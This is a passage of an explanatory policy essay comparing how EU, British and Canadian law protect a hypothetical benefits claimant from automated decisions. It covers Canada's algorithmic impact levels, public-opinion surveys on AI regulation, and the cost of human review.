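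That regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning that includes a conclusion or outcome. This should make it harder for an agency to argue that its system only assessed Maria without deciding anything. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the test could change without another Act of Parliament.

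The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently and are unsure which decisions the rules cover. Chambers quotes the regulator's conclusion that more safeguards will need to apply in recruitment than its evidence suggests are in place. Some rejected applicants may therefore have a right to human review that nobody has told them about.

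Benefit claimants can also ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider a refusal and then appeal to an independent tribunal, whether a person or a computer made the decision. An appeal is probably more useful to Maria than data protection law, because the tribunal can replace the decision and award the benefit.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so it still applies when an official signs off on the decision.

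Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with about 100 items. These include what the system decides, whose data it uses, and how serious and how reversible its effects could be. Each answer earns points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum sets the impact level.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision | Expert review before use |
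|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system | At least one |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human | At least one |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | A human | At least two |

The other duties also grow with the level. At level I, the department need only post a general explanation of common results on a website. At levels III and IV, it must give a meaningful explanation with every refusal. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. At every level, the department must test its data for bias and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

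A department can lower its score by taking precautions, such as consulting experts and checking the quality of its data. If it earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, the questionnaire deducts 15% from its risk score. An invented example:

A benefits system with a risk score of 58% is at level III. The 15% deduction lowers its score to 49.3%, which moves it to level II.

The department no longer needs a human to make the final decision, although the same people could lose the same benefit. This makes sense if the human is there only to catch errors and the precautions have made errors rarer. It would disappoint people who want a human for other reasons, as the job applicants in Wang and colleagues' experiment seemed to.

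Canada's federal government runs unemployment insurance, so the directive would cover Maria's claim. If the system were at level III, a person would have to decide whether she had good reason to leave her job. At level II, the system could refuse her claim on its own. Either way, she could ask for reconsideration under the existing procedure and then appeal to a tribunal. The directive would not apply if she had claimed social assistance (welfare), because the provinces run those programmes.

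The directive's main weakness is enforcement. Departments fill in their own questionnaires, and the directive is government policy, not a statute that gives claimants new rights. Departments must publish their assessments, but they had published fewer than two dozen in 2024, when researchers at Western University listed about 300 federal uses of automated tools. Outsiders could therefore seldom check whether a department had put a system at the right level. The difference does not measure violations, since many of those tools made no decisions about individuals and some predated the directive.

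In a published assessment, Canada's immigration department disclosed that its system for sorting visitor visa applications can approve the eligibility of routine cases but cannot refuse anyone. Officers decide the rest, so no applicant is refused a visa without human review. A mistaken approval may still harm the public.

### The three systems and the six safeguards

The table shows how far each body of law would give Maria the protections that surveys and experiments ask about.

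| Safeguard | European Union | Britain | Canada (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes for fully automated decisions; for AI advice once Article 26 applies | Yes for fully automated decisions | Yes from level II |
| Human final decision | Only if no exception applies | No | Yes at levels III and IV |
| Explanation | The system's logic under the GDPR; the main elements of the decision under Article 86 | Information about the decision | With every refusal at levels III and IV |
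| Opt-out | No general right if a law authorises automation | No general right | No |
| Appeal | Depends on the authorising law and national benefits law | Human review on request, and an independent tribunal | Existing appeal procedures |
| Bias audit | Developer's own checks; no independent audit required for benefits | No general requirement | Bias testing and expert review, but no regular independent audit |

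The largest gap between these rules and what the public wants is the right to opt out. Most Americans in the Johns Hopkins poll wanted a right to deal with a person in government services, but none of the three systems would reliably let Maria choose a person before the decision was made. Britain provides one afterwards, which may satisfy people who mainly want mistakes corrected, but Maria would still have no income while she waited.

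None of the European, British or Canadian rules requires the published annual audits that New York City requires for hiring tools, though job applicants' choices suggest that the public may complain little about this.

Canada guarantees more protections as the stakes rise, while the Danes in Holm and colleagues' survey wanted almost the same protections whatever the stakes. But officials' time costs money, so a government has good reason to spend more of it on decisions that could leave someone without income.

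### Who should write and enforce the rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg tested what kinds of AI regulation people prefer. In a conjoint experiment run in December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries evaluated proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked at national or international level.

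On average, people chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones (about 56% to 44%). They also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but only about a quarter as strongly. There were some clear differences between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
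| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

China's result also leaned towards safety, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology, and that Brazilians and South Africans may be more open to private regulation because their governments are less equipped to regulate complex technology. The experiment did not test either explanation.

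People preferred government authority in policing and warfare but had no clear preference between governments and firms in the workplace. Even the less popular options scored above the middle of the rating scale, so someone who chose a safety-first proposal did not necessarily object to the alternative. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach is closest to what people want and the American approach furthest from it, even among Americans.

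That conclusion is about broad priorities. Respondents could choose "safety" without knowing whether it meant a human decision, an appeal or a test before release, and no proposal stated a cost. The experiment therefore supports having safety rules more than it supports any particular provision of the AI Act.

AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an online survey, conducted in April 2025, of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents generally wanted governments to decide when AI is safe and did not want companies to develop it without government restrictions. They strongly supported a right for users to complain when a system does not respect their rights. They also thought that only high-risk systems should be regulated, and the AI Act's strictest duties are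 roughly limited to such systems.

AlgoSoc reports no notable differences between countries on these points, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg found Brazilians leaning towards self-regulation. The studies' different methods may explain this. AlgoSoc's respondents rated statements one at a time, so they could agree that government should judge safety and also want firms to take responsibility, while Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment made participants choose. AlgoSoc also notes that many people were ambivalent about how to regulate AI, so it would be unwise to infer detailed policy preferences from the results.

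Both studies contrast government with companies, but in Maria's case the government itself uses the AI. Someone who trusts the government to regulate a bank may not trust it to check its own benefits office.

### Cost and delay

Rules that require human work can be expensive. In a hypothetical country with a million benefit claims a year, having an official spend 15 minutes reading each one would take 250,000 hours, or the work of roughly 150 full-time staff. If the agency cannot hire them, people with simple claims will wait longer for money they are owed, and some of them would reasonably prefer an immediate automated payment.

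Smaller companies may find it harder than large ones to afford compliance with legal duties. AlgoSoc quotes the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for companies that would have to comply, which argues that premature regulation would "stifle innovation and hinder new entrants". EU lawmakers, however, reached a related conclusion about their own Act. In their 2026 amendment, they acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and warned that keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs.

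The amendment attributes much of that burden to late standards and to authorities that member states had not yet set up. Companies would have had to comply before knowing exactly what compliance required. This is a good reason to publish standards before imposing duties that depend on them. It is a weaker reason to delay telling Maria that a system assessed her claim, because telling her requires no technical standard. The ICO's draft impact assessment also counts the cost to organisations of learning the new rules, while arguing that clearer guidance gives them certainty.

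Britain partly addresses the concern about cost by paying for human review only when someone asks for it. But Maria might be too busy caring for her mother to ask, or might assume that an official has already considered her reasons.
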